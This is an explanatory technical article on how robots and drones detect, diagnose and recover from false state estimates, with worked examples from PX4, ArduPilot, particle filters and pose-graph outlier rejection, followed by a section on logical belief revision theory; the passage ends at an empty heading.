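Voting works only if sensors fail for separate reasons. If three sensors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a trip, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on about 3 trips in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables all three, such as ice or a software bug, that rises to about 100 trips in a million, more than 30 times as many.

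Engineers can add such common causes to the list of possible faults. Hu and colleagues assume that a fault across a whole satellite system is ten times as likely as a fault in any one satellite. They also compute a second position from the same satellite signals, but use it only to issue warnings, because it isn't independent.

A shared map causes the same trouble. In *When to Trust the BIM*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) study a robot that locates itself by comparing laser scans with a building's digital design model. If a scan shows a room 20 cm from its place in the model, either the builders put the room in the wrong place or the robot's position estimate is off by 20 cm. Both errors produce identical data inside that room, so more scans there don't help. The robot can tell which error it is only later, when it sees a wall outside the door.

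Their software reports a cause only if the geometry identifies it. They tested it on 7,200 simulated conflicts that it could detect but probably not explain. A version forced to choose the best-fitting explanation was wrong 51% of the time. The cautious version answered in only 120 cases and was wrong in one. In 5,600 cases where the geometry identified the cause, neither version made a mistake.

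The method assumes that only one thing is wrong at a time. On one floor of a real university building, no single cause fitted the data in about a fifth of the outputs, and the software withdrew its position estimate. In a laboratory test, the researchers shifted the whole room in the data, and the robot's estimated position moved by 99.8% of the shift.

Two predictions from one neural network are even less independent. In *Confidently Lost*, Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera (2026) examined a mapping system that predicts a scene's geometry from two camera images and accepts a match if the predictions for both views agree within 10 cm. In near-darkness, the network produced the same false geometry for both views. Two images of pure noise scored 0.936 for agreement, and a real pair of dark images scored 0.935. On one dark recording, the system processed 1,605 images at normal speed and reported no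 error, but kept only seven of them for its map. More than 95% of the matches it accepted were wrong.

When a camera and a radar disagree, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests predicting the current scene from earlier ones and favouring the sensor that better matches the prediction. This could expose a sudden camera fault. But the prediction comes from the car's belief, so if that belief has been wrong for several frames, this method will favour whichever sensor shares the error.

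### How well do recent monitors work?

Some monitors look for signs of failure in the estimator's output, without a second sensor. Lanegger and colleagues noticed that when a drone's motion sensors conflict with its camera, lidar or radar, the estimated velocity becomes jittery. Their monitor raises an alarm if the velocity estimate has too much power at high frequencies. Rajule and colleagues instead take it as a warning sign when a network's two predictions agree unusually closely.

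Other monitors watch a robot as it performs a task. *OGAM* (2026) tracks which objects receive attention inside a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into motor commands. *RoboMonitor* (2026) detects failures during a task and triggers a prepared recovery.

| Monitor | Conditions | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanegger and colleagues | 23 minutes of outdoor drone data, three estimators | 51–58% | 16–40% of alarms |
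| Rajule and colleagues | 66 mapping runs on recorded images | 9 of 11 | 0 of 55 working runs |
| *OGAM* | Four robot models with reworded instructions | 87–100% | 3–5% of successful runs |
| *RoboMonitor* | 40 simulated sorting trials | 11 of 12 | None |
| *RoboMonitor* | 40 real packing trials | 15 of 18 | None |

These rates may not carry over to other conditions. Rajule and colleagues chose their alarm threshold using the same 66 runs, and the alarm then went off on a walking robot whose mapping was working. In Lanegger and colleagues' healthy data, the drone averaged only 0.14 m/s, and fast flight also adds high-frequency power.

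The value of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. The best model in the *OGAM* tests failed on 8% of the reworded instructions. At that rate, if a monitor catches 90% of failures and stops 4% of successful runs, about a third of its stops will be false. If the robot failed only once in 1,000 tasks, the same monitor would make about 44 false stops for every correct one.

### Acting to find out

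When several explanations fit the same readings, the machine can take an action that should produce different readings depending on which explanation is correct. After the drone's range reading jumps by 10 m, at least three explanations are possible, and the table shows how the reading should change under each.

| Explanation | Keep hovering | Climb 5 m | Fly back the way it came |
|---|---|---|---|
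| The range finder is stuck | No change | No change | No change |
| It now reads 10 m too high | No change | Up 5 m | No change |
| The drone has passed the edge of the roof | No change | Up 5 m | Down 10 m |

Hovering produces more readings but no evidence about the cause. Climbing shows whether the sensor is stuck, and flying back distinguishes the roof edge from the other two causes. Since the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1 m, one or two readings after each movement should be enough.

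Touch can do the same for the kitchen robot. Suppose the mug is equally likely to be gone or hidden from the camera by glare. The robot reaches for the mug's recorded position with a touch sensor that detects a mug 95% of the time when one is there and reports a false contact 2% of the time when none is. If it feels nothing, the odds that the mug is gone are 0.98 to 0.05, or about 20 to 1.

The same principle applies to faults in the machine itself. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which one of two controls has lost half its effect. If the machine never uses that control, no amount of data will reveal the fault. The choice of action can also greatly affect how quickly the machine detects a fault. In *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024), the same fault took one step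 to detect with some commands and more than 42 with others.

Kong and colleagues' software automatically chooses commands that help tell the possible explanations apart. For each possible command, it predicts the next reading under every explanation and measures how far apart each pair of predictions is, relative to the expected noise. It picks the command with the largest geometric mean of these separations. The geometric mean is zero if any pair is indistinguishable, whereas an ordinary average could be high because of one very distinct pair, even if the true fault looked the same as another.

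They tested this on a simulated Mars satellite that might have lost some of its turning power on one of three axes. When the satellite followed its normal commands, the software failed to identify the fault in more than 45% of trials, even with long records. Choosing commands that would help diagnose the fault greatly reduced the failures, and errors of up to 10% in the fault models made little difference. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to robots that navigate with cameras and lidar.

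If the true fault is not on the list of explanations, comparing their probabilities will still select one of the wrong ones. In another simulation, Kong and colleagues left the true fault off the list in 20% of trials. Without a further check, the failure rate levelled off at 20%, however much data the software had. To address this, they run a chi-square test on each explanation and reject any that fits the data badly, even if that leaves none. Schiaparelli's software needed such a check because it allowed only for a radar fault.

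A test must also be safe under every explanation that is still possible. After the San Francisco collision, rolling forward a little could have shown whether something was under the robotaxi, but it would have injured the woman further. The robotaxi could have checked its side camera without that risk.

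## How can an estimator be brought back to the truth?

When software flags its estimate as wrong, it can raise the uncertainty it assigns to that estimate, restart from a measurement, or switch to another estimate that it has kept running. Each method depends on some source of information being correct, and can ruin a good estimate if that source is wrong.

### Raising the uncertainty

After the drone flew off the roof, the filter without process noise rejected every new reading because its variance P was too small. The software can make the filter accept readings again by raising P, which engineers call covariance inflation. The filter accepts the 10 m jump only once P has risen about 1,000-fold, from 1/99 m² to 10.11 m².

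A simple rule is to double P after every rejected reading. Ten doublings raise it to 10.3 m². The next reading passes the gate with a gain of 0.91, and after ten accepted readings the remaining error averages about 10 cm. An isolated spike does little harm because one doubling widens the gate by only 1.5 cm.

The filter can also discount old data by dividing P by a constant slightly below one at every step. With a constant of 0.9, the gain settles at 0.1, about the same as with process noise of 0.01 m² per step. But P now grows exponentially during a run of rejections, so the gate opens after 43 of them instead of about 1,000. This growth becomes a problem if the sensor stops sending readings. After 200 steps without one, the filter's standard deviation is 12 km, and it will accept almost any value as the next reading.

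Both rules assume that the sensor is right. If the range finder had been stuck at a value 10 m too high, ten doublings would have moved a correct estimate 9 m away from the truth. *Using PX4's Navigation Filter (EKF2)*, a guide from the makers of the open-source drone autopilot PX4, describes a milder form of this trade-off. If vibration makes the height estimate diverge, the guide recommends doubling the width of the height sensor's gate and raising the accelerometer's noise setting. It warns that this makes the filter more sensitive to errors in the barometer and in satellite measurements of vertical speed.

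### Starting again from a measurement

A reset replaces the estimate with a measurement and sets P to that measurement's variance. The drone would recover from the 10 m jump in one step, to within the range finder's noise of 1 m.

PX4 resets its height estimate after five seconds of inconsistent range readings, but only if the range finder is the drone's only active source of height. If a barometer or satellite receiver is also supplying the height, PX4 marks the range finder as faulty and keeps using the other sources. At the edge of the roof, a drone with a barometer would keep a good estimate of its altitude but wrongly mark a working range finder as faulty.

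PX4 offers two settings for satellite positions. The default, "automatic", assumes that satellite navigation is generally reliable. "Dead-reckoning" is for flights where the signal may be lost permanently, and avoids resets while the drone has another source of position or speed. The table shows what happens if an operator switches satellite navigation on during a flight and the satellite position is far from the drone's estimate.

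| Setting | The satellite position is right | The satellite position is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The drone resets to the correct position | The drone resets to the false position |
| Dead-reckoning | The drone labels the correct data as faulty and keeps its false estimate | The drone rejects the false position |

One setting can reset the drone's estimate to a false position, which PX4's guide calls "potentially dangerous". The other can preserve a false belief, so the choice depends on whether the satellite signal or the drone's own estimate is more likely to fail on that flight. Neither setting can detect a false satellite position when the drone starts up, because the software has no earlier estimate to compare it with. The operator has to notice the error on the map and enter the correct position.

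A reset also has to cover every quantity the error has affected. Suppose a drone's filter spends a minute reconciling a false position with its motion sensors and learns a false accelerometer bias of 0.1 m/s². If the software resets only the position and velocity, that bias will push the estimate 5 m off in ten seconds unless new readings correct it. DART's repeated resets failed similarly because each one restored the same velocity error. Hitomi's reset failed because the star readings stopped before the new estimate had settled.

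The restart can come from a different estimator instead of a sensor. *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)*, from the open-source autopilot project ArduPilot, describes such a fallback in its software for planes and ground vehicles. The software switches to a simpler attitude estimator if the Kalman filter becomes unhealthy, or if the filter is not using satellite data although the receiver has a good fix. The second condition would catch a filter whose gate is rejecting data from a working receiver.

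### Keeping rival estimates

A single filter has to accept or reject a surprising reading before later readings can show whether it was a random spike. The software can instead run two filters side by side, one assuming the drone is still at its old height and the other assuming it is at the height the new reading indicates, and keep whichever better matches the next readings.

The interacting multiple model (IMM) estimator works this way. It runs several Kalman filters with different models of motion, for example one for a car that keeps its speed and one for a car that brakes. Each cycle has four steps:

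1. Mix the filters' estimates, allowing for a small chance that the object has just changed its behaviour.
2. Let each filter predict and update as usual.
3. Multiply each model's probability by how well it predicted the reading, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one.
4. Output the average of the estimates, weighted by those probabilities.

Step 1 always allows some chance of a change, so no model's probability falls to zero, and a model that was wrong for an hour can take over within a few readings. But the average in step 4 can mislead a planner. If the drone's old height has a probability of 0.91 and a height 10 m greater has 0.09, the average is 0.9 m above the old height, which is wrong under both hypotheses. The method also can't help if none of its models fits. Uber's software had no model of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and running its other models in parallel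 would not have supplied one.

When it is unclear which object a reading came from, multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several complete assignments of readings to objects and postpones choosing among them. If every reading has two possible sources, there are 1,024 assignments after ten readings and over a billion after thirty, so the software has to drop the unlikely ones. If it drops the true assignment, it has the same problem as a particle filter with no particle near the truth.

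*Portable Multi-Hypothesis Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (2022) applies the idea to robots with a map. Its method runs several groups of particles, takes the robot's position from the most reliable group, and starts new groups where the latest scan matches the map. A group at the true location can therefore survive even while the method is taking the position from another group.

PX4 and ArduPilot can run several filters in parallel, mainly to guard against bad sensors. By default PX4 runs one filter, which protects against lost data but not inaccurate data. A user can have it run one filter for every combination of motion sensor and magnetometer, up to 16 in theory, and the software selects the filter whose data are most consistent. PX4's developers found that one common flight processor could handle four filters.

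ArduPilot runs one filter, which it calls a lane, for each motion sensor. According to *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching*, it accumulates each lane's errors relative to the lane in use and switches lanes when the difference passes a threshold. A badly set threshold could lead to the loss of the vehicle. By default, all lanes share the same satellite receiver, barometer, compass and airspeed sensor, so an error in one of these affects every lane. A user has to turn on a setting called affinity to give the lanes different ones.

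PX4 can also correct a false belief about the drone's heading. If steel near the take-off point disturbs the compass, the drone may correct its drift in the wrong direction and fly away. *PX4 state estimation update* (Riseborough, 2020) describes five small filters that estimate the heading without the compass. They compare the drone's measured accelerations with its movement according to the satellite receiver, and the software combines the five results into a weighted estimate. If navigation fails after take-off and the compass appears to be the cause, PX4 resets the main filter's heading to this estimate and stops using the compass. The filters can do this only once the drone has moved horizontally, because the heading can't be worked out from the motion of a hovering drone.

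### The kidnapped robot

A particle filter can't recover from a kidnapping if all its particles are in the wrong room. Thrun and colleagues describe a standard remedy, augmented Monte Carlo localisation, which scatters some new particles at random over the map when the existing ones start to match the sensor readings poorly.

After each reading, the software calculates w, the average likelihood that the particles give to that reading, before rescaling. It keeps two running averages of w:

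w_slow ← w_slow + α_slow × (w − w_slow)

w_fast ← w_fast + α_fast × (w − w_fast)

Because α_fast is much larger than α_slow, w_fast soon reflects the latest fit, while w_slow reflects the long-term fit. The share of particles that the software replaces with random ones is

max(0, 1 − w_fast / w_slow)

Suppose w has long been 0.5 and drops to 0.05 when someone moves the robot. Suppose also that no random particle lands at the robot's new position, so w stays at 0.05. The table uses α_fast = 0.1 and α_slow = 0.001.

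| Updates since the move | w_fast | w_slow | Random particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.491 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.215 | 77% |
| 5,000 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 6% |

The search thus begins within a few updates but fades if it fails for long enough, because the slower average adjusts to the bad fit. Nav2's *configuring amcl* suggests the two constants in the table, but Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, sets both to zero by default. The two averages then never change, and the software adds no random particles unless the user changes the settings.

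Random particles help only if one lands close to the robot. On a floor of 600 m², a particle with a random position and heading has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of landing within half a metre and 10° of the truth. In a room of 36 m² where a sensor measures the heading, the chance is about 1 in 46. *Sensor Resetting Localization for Poorly Modelled Mobile Robots* (2000) describes an older method that raises this chance by placing the new particles where the current sensor readings suggest the robot could be. The method was used on legged robots that played football.

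The rule can also react to a change in the world as if the robot had moved. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments*, simulated a small drone with four range sensors among moving obstacles. A plain particle filter had average errors of 6 to 12 cm on four courses. Adding random particles raised the errors to between 13 and 73 cm, because each obstacle that crossed a beam lowered the fit and scattered the particles. The errors were about 5 cm with a version that first discarded readings that did not match the map and never replaced more than 30% of the particles at once.

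But the software uses the drone's previous estimated position to judge whether a reading matches the map, so this check is another gate that depends on the existing belief. If that estimate is badly wrong, the software may discard all four readings, in which case it leaves both running averages unchanged and adds no random particles. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar rarely saw this happen, and suggest temporarily using all the readings after several such updates in a row.

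### Removing a false match from a map

A false match between two similar places distorts the map far beyond those places. Suppose a robot drives 10 m along a corridor in ten steps, each measured with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and its software wrongly matches the far end with the start to the same precision. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its variance. Here it shrinks the corridor on the map to 0.9 m, leaving a sum of 909.

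Switchable constraints, which *AEROS* (2021) credits to Sünderhauf and Protzel, give each match a switch between 0 and 1 that multiplies its error. Turning a switch down adds a penalty, because otherwise the optimiser would turn off every match. With a penalty of 9 for turning a match off completely, the optimiser can reduce the total it minimises from 909 to 9 by dropping the false match, and the estimated corridor length returns to 10 m. In this example, the optimiser keeps any match that disagrees with the measured steps by less than about 1 m. If the wheels had slipped by 2 m, it would also drop a correct match.

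Dynamic covariance scaling uses the same idea without the extra variables. It calculates the multiplier as min(1, 2Φ / (Φ + χ²)), where χ² is the match's current squared error divided by its variance and Φ is a constant that the engineer chooses. For the false match in the corridor, χ² starts at 10,000, so with Φ = 1 the multiplier is 0.0002. The method's weakness is that it depends on the starting map. *Convex Relaxations for Pose Graph Optimization with Outliers* (2018) tested it with some false odometry (measurements of the robot's own movement), which made the starting map wrong. The method then disabled correct constraints that disagreed with that map.

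Graduated non-convexity tries to avoid this by reducing the influence of bad matches gradually. In *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception*, Yang, Antonante and colleagues (2019) begin with a version of the problem in which even bad matches keep much of their influence. They solve it, lower the weight of the matches that fit badly, make the weighting rule slightly stricter and solve it again. In one of their two versions of the method, the worst match starts with a weight of 0.44. If its error stays at ten times the largest error expected of a correct match, its weight falls to 0.0001 after about 16 rounds. The method needs no starting guess, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. On one standard set of recorded data, it gave acceptable maps until 70–80% of the matches were false, and on another it still worked when 90% were false.

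Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer (2026) compared these methods and added their own, TACO. It tests each match as it arrives by solving only the part of the map that the match affects. After every ten accepted matches, TACO checks them again with switchable constraints and re-optimises the trajectory if it removes any. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a typical position error below 0.75 m.

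| Share of false matches | Switchable constraints | Dynamic covariance scaling | Graduated non-convexity | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, flat maps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50%, flat maps | 95% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| 90%, flat maps | 87% | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| 50%, three-dimensional maps | 97% | 100% | 43% | 83% |

TACO's advantage is speed. On flat maps where half the matches were false, it took 45 milliseconds on average after each new match, compared with 3.5 seconds for dynamic covariance scaling and 23 seconds for graduated non-convexity. A robot that waits 23 seconds for a corrected map has to keep driving on the old one or stop. The second check raised TACO's success rate at 50% false matches from 67.5% to 90%. But TACO doesn't reconsider matches it has rejected, so any correct match it rejects stays out of the map.

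Graduated non-convexity did worse in Olivastri and colleagues' tests than Yang and colleagues' results would suggest. This may be because Yang and colleagues paired it with a solver that needs no starting guess, while Olivastri and colleagues ran every method in a framework that improves an existing map step by step.

In both studies, the researchers created false matches by linking random places, so the false matches mostly contradicted one another. In a building with two identical corridors, all the false matches may support the same wrong map, so the success rates could be much lower. The methods also don't defend against deliberate deception. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) argues that graduated non-convexity and a related method cope well with look-alike places but can't reliably reject misleading data from another robot.

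### What else has to change after a correction

After correcting a position estimate, the software must also update anything it derived from the old one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that robots often build their detailed maps outside the optimiser, using its estimated positions. If the optimiser moves those positions by 5 m, the software has to redraw the walls from the stored scans, or the map will show each wall twice.

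When a robot corrects its own position, it must also correct the map position of any object, such as a parked car, that it located by measuring from its old, false position. It must not move objects whose coordinates came from elsewhere, such as a charging station taken from the building's plans. The software can tell the two kinds apart only if it has recorded where each position came from. It also has to plan the route again, because a path that was clear from the old position may lead through a wall from the new one.

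A sudden correction to the estimate can make a drone's motors react violently. If the controller commands 1 m/s of speed for every metre of position error, a 10 m correction makes it immediately command 10 m/s. Software that calculates speed from positions 0.1 seconds apart would read the same correction as 100 m/s. PX4 therefore reports its resets. tlab-uav's *px4 ecl state reset* lists message fields that give the size of a jump in velocity or heading, and a counter that shows when a reset has occurred. A controller can use such fields to subtract the jump.

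The right next step for the controller depends on the task. A drone meant to hover in place can shift its target by the same amount as the estimate and stay still. A drone flying to a fixed point on the map should keep its target and turn towards it at a limited speed. The software can also apply the correction gradually, which is gentler on the motors but means acting on an estimate known to be wrong. If the software spreads a 10 m correction evenly over five seconds, the estimate is still 5 m off halfway through.

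### Testing recovery by injecting an error

Researchers can test recovery without waiting for a rare failure. They let the estimator settle, give it a false state, keep feeding it good readings, and measure whether and when the error falls below a set limit. They can create the false state by moving the robot, corrupting a sensor or adding false matches to recorded data.

The autopilot developers have published mostly simple demonstrations. In PX4's *EKF: Improve robustness of yaw reset to bad inertial data*, a developer rotated the simulated compass data by 180°, which made the drone fly away until the software reset its heading. ArduPilot's developers froze a simulated barometer, and the software switched lanes once the plane climbed. They got similar results with a frozen airspeed sensor, a noisy satellite receiver and a shifted compass. These tests show that the mechanisms can work, but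 the developers don't report a recovery rate.

Tests with kidnapped robots are more informative. In *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026), researchers picked up a real robot and put it down at ten places in each of three buildings or rooms, with people standing nearby. They compared Nav2's particle filter with their own method, which recalculates at every step all the positions that fit the distance readings, then uses the robot's movement to choose between them.

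| Place | New method | Average time | Nav2's particle filter | Average time when it settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 20 m² | 10 of 10 | under 1 s | 7 of 10 | 59 s |
| Flat, 70 m² | 10 of 10 | 12.3 s | 2 of 10 | 57 s |
| Office floor, 600 m² | 10 of 10 | 15.7 s | 0 of 10 | – |

The researchers started Nav2's search of the whole map as soon as they put the robot down, so Nav2's times exclude the delay in detecting the kidnapping. They counted a trial as a success when the method settled on a single position. With ten trials per place, even ten successes are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 69%. The new method can also temporarily lose track of the robot's position when many moving obstacles surround the robot.

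Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar moved their simulated drone to another place for ten seconds. Their filter recovered 2.9 seconds after the move began and the plain particle filter after 16.9 seconds, but they report only one such scenario. *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (2025) locates a stationary robot from a single laser scan. In two indoor settings, its method had a success rate about 27 percentage points above the best alternative's and mostly took less than 1.6 seconds. A Kalman filter has no such search, and in *Hybrid Neural Network-Based Indoor Localisation System for Mobile Robots Using CSI Data* (2025) it took a long time to reach the new position after a simulated kidnapping.

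A recovery routine can itself act on a false estimate. The ground robot in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) follows a line on the floor and, when it loses the line, can drive back to where it last saw the line. It found the line again in 103 of 119 cases, in a median of 3.26 seconds. In some of the 16 failures, the robot's estimate of its own movement had drifted, and the routine drove the robot further from the line.

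## What does the theory of belief revision say about giving up a belief?

Many robot programs store beliefs as statements, which have no variance to inflate. When an observation contradicts them, the program has to choose which statement to drop. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed the theory of belief revision since the 1970s to deal with this choice.

Suppose a robot that fetches drinks believes four things:

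- It is holding the cup.
- The cup is full.
- The table is clear.
- There is only one cup in the room.

Its camera then detects a cup on the floor. A cup in the gripper can't also be on the floor, so if the detection is correct, either the first belief or the fourth is false.

### Adding, removing and revising

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory in 1985, and it is known by their initials, AGM. It treats the robot's beliefs as a set K that contains its statements and everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on this set:

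- Expansion, K + p, adds the statement p and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough statements that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever is necessary to keep the set consistent.

Expansion alone would ruin the robot's beliefs. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot would believe both that the table is clear and that it isn't, and its planner could prove that any action is safe. Revision therefore contracts before it expands:

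K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". The robot first gives up "there is no cup on the floor", along with enough other beliefs that the remaining ones no longer imply it, and then adds "there is a cup on the floor".

The theory sets six basic requirements, called postulates, for any reasonable revision.

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | The new set contains everything that follows from it |
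| Success | The new set contains the observation |
| Inclusion | The new set contains nothing beyond the old beliefs, the observation and what follows from them together |
| Vacuity | If the observation contradicts nothing, the robot simply adds it |
| Consistency | The new set is free of contradictions, unless the observation contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | Two logically equivalent observations have the same effect |

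Under the rules of belief revision, a robot can give up any belief that is not a logical truth, even one it treated as certain. A robot using only Bayes' rule could not give up a belief it held as certain, because the rule never lowers a probability of exactly 1.

### Which belief goes first?

The postulates allow the robot to respond to the cup on the floor in two very different ways:

- It gives up "I am holding the cup". It now believes that the only cup in the room is on the floor, and it goes to pick it up.
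- It gives up "there is only one cup". It now believes that it is holding one cup and that a second is on the floor, and it carries on to the table with an empty gripper.

If the robot did drop its cup, the second revision keeps the false belief and still satisfies all six postulates. The postulates even allow a robot to discard all its old beliefs whenever an observation contradicts any of them, so that it no longer has a belief about whether the table is clear. Later researchers added conditions that protect unrelated beliefs.

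Gärdenfors proposed choosing between possible revisions by ranking beliefs in order of entrenchment and giving up the least entrenched first. A belief must be at least as entrenched as any belief that implies it. For example, "I am holding something" must rank at least as high as "I am holding the cup", because the robot can't give up the first belief and keep the second.

Gärdenfors based the ranking on how useful a belief is for explaining things, so a law of nature normally outranks a single fact. For a robot, error rates would make more sense. If one grasp in 20 fails and the list of objects in the room is wrong one time in 200, the robot should give up "I am holding the cup" first.

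In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern criticise the theory because the ranking is not part of the set K. Two robots with the same beliefs can revise them differently if one gives more weight to its gripper and the other to its list of objects. An engineer who has only a log of a robot's beliefs therefore can't predict which one it will drop. The ranking may also change as the robot learns, so one observation can affect how it handles the next.

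### Was the robot wrong, or did the world change?

A robot that believes it is holding a cup may never have picked it up, or may have just dropped it. The belief is now false in both cases, but the robot should respond differently in each.

| | The grasp failed at the start | The cup slipped just now |
|---|---|---|
| Was the cup ever full? | No, the robot ran the tap over an empty gripper | Yes |
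| State of the floor | Probably dry | Probably wet, perhaps with broken pieces |
| Next action | Pick up the cup and fill it | Keep the wheels out of the water and fetch a cloth |

Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish revision from update in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), and argue that the two need substantially different postulates. Revision corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, while update changes them to match a world that has changed, for example through a robot's own actions.

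The two operations can lead to different conclusions from the same statement. Suppose the robot knows that someone left one cup, either on the table or on the floor. If it learns that a cup was on the floor all along, it can conclude that there is no cup on the table. If it learns that someone has just put a cup on the floor, it can't conclude this, because the original cup may still be on the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives the same example with a book and a magazine, suggests attaching a time to each statement, so that "there was a cup on the floor at 10:00" and "there is a cup on the floor at 10:05" have different consequences.

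The robot can't tell from time stamps which case it is in, because a single image of a cup on the floor fits both. It needs other evidence, such as a record of whether the gripper's touch sensor detected contact after the grasp.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates don't fit every robot either. One of them requires that updating with something the robot already believes changes nothing. But an action can have side effects. A robot that closes its gripper to make sure it is holding a paper cup may crush a cup it was already holding. In *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, Part II* (1994), Friedman and Halpern conclude that this account of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

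### Revising more than once

The AGM postulates cover a single revision, but a robot revises its beliefs with almost every camera frame. *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) showed that the postulates permit improper responses to a sequence of observations, because they do too little to preserve conditional beliefs, such as "if I see a cup on the floor, I will conclude that I dropped mine".

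They proposed four more postulates, based on the idea that learning p should not change the order of plausibility among the situations in which p is true, or among those in which p is false. It should only change how situations in one group rank relative to those in the other.

The second of the four postulates is risky for a robot. It requires that when a later observation contradicts an earlier one, the robot end up with the beliefs it would have if it had made only the later one. Suppose the robot believes that the floor is dry and has no cup on it. Its camera software reports "there is a cup on the floor and the floor is wet". After a closer look, it reports "there is no cup on the floor". The robot must then return to its original beliefs, including that the floor is dry, and may drive through the puddle. If the program treats the cup and the water as separate statements, the postulate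 no longer forces this mistake. The results of repeated revision can therefore depend on how a programmer divides the sensor's report. Researchers still disagree widely about which rules are adequate.

### When the observation may be false

Success is the requirement that the robot believe its latest observation. It is hard to defend for a machine with imperfect sensors. If a reflection makes the detector report a cup on the floor, the robot has to give up its true belief that the floor is clear. If the detector then switches back and forth between "cup" and "no cup", the belief changes with each switch. Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* that the robot would ignore how often each report had occurred, even if one had occurred twice as often as the other.

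Friedman and Halpern say the problem comes from confusing observing something with accepting it. In their example, a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster drops a 5 kg textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. The scientist will probably not abandon the belief after one experiment, but might after several. Success, the rule that new information must be believed, is reasonable if it applies only to statements the robot has already accepted, but then the theory doesn't explain how the robot should decide what to accept.

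Non-prioritised revision drops the requirement, so the robot may reject an observation. There are several versions:

- In semi-revision, the robot accepts an observation only if it is worth more than the beliefs it contradicts.
- In screened revision, which Makinson proposed, some core beliefs are immune, and the robot rejects any observation that conflicts with them.
- In selective revision, the robot may accept part of an observation, such as "there is something white on the floor".

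Screened revision works like an innovation gate. If "I am holding the cup" is a core belief, the robot rejects every sighting of the cup on the floor, no matter how many there are, just as Hitomi's software rejected its star readings.

Boutilier and colleagues avoid this by letting rejected observations count. They use ranking functions, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced, to give each possible state of the world a whole-number rank. The most plausible states have rank 0, and one can read each step up in rank as roughly a tenfold drop in probability. The robot believes whatever is true in all the states with rank 0.

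Suppose a dropped cup has rank 3 and an unnoticed second cup has rank 4. A false sighting has rank 2, so each sighting adds 2 to the rank of any state in which the floor is empty. The program then subtracts the lowest rank from every state's rank, so the best explanation has rank 0.

| Explanation | Before | After one sighting | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is holding the only cup, and the detector is wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
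| The robot has dropped the cup | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| There is a second cup | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

After one sighting, the robot still believes that it is holding the cup, but less firmly, and it gives up the belief after the second. This way of updating is close to Bayes' rule with rounded logarithms, and it has the same weakness when errors share a cause.

Another solution is to have the robot accept "the detector reported a cup on the floor" instead of "there is a cup on the floor", because the report happened even if the detector was wrong. The programmer then has to specify how the detector's reports relate to actual cups, which again means modeling the sensor's errors.

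### Recording the reasons for a belief

If the robot correctly gives up "I am holding the cup", it can still believe that the cup is full, because none of its four statements connects falling with spilling. It may then try to serve the cup it finds on the floor.

A truth maintenance system, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, prevents this by storing the reasons for each conclusion. Here the program would record that the cup is full because the robot filled it and has held it upright since. When the system withdraws "I am holding the cup", the second reason fails, so it also withdraws "the cup is full". It keeps "the table is clear" because that conclusion has a separate reason, a camera image. When the system finds a contradiction, it traces the reasons back to the assumptions that led to it and withdraws one of those assumptions.

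Johan de Kleer's 1986 version of the truth maintenance system stores with each conclusion every minimal set of assumptions that supports it. The program can then compare "I dropped the cup" with "there are two cups" without repeating its reasoning each time it switches between them. The drawback is that only 20 assumptions can form more than a million possible sets.

Belief revision expresses the same idea with a belief base, a list of the statements that the robot holds independently. The robot derives its other beliefs from this list and drops them when they lose their support. Two robots can therefore believe the same things but revise them differently. If one inferred that the cup was full and the other stored it as a separate fact, only the first will drop that belief when it stops believing the cup is there. Truth maintenance likewise depends on programmers recording the right reasons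 for each belief.

Belief bases also avoid a disputed consequence of the original theory. The AGM postulates for contraction include recovery, which requires a robot that removes a belief and later adds it back to regain every belief it lost in the removal. Suppose the robot discovers that its gripper camera has been replaying an old recording, so it gives up "I am holding something" and with it "I am holding the cup". The touch sensor then reports contact, and the robot again believes it is holding something. Under recovery, it must also believe again that it is holding the cup, although the only evidence for the cup was the old recording and the object could be a sponge.

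### Belief change in a robot program

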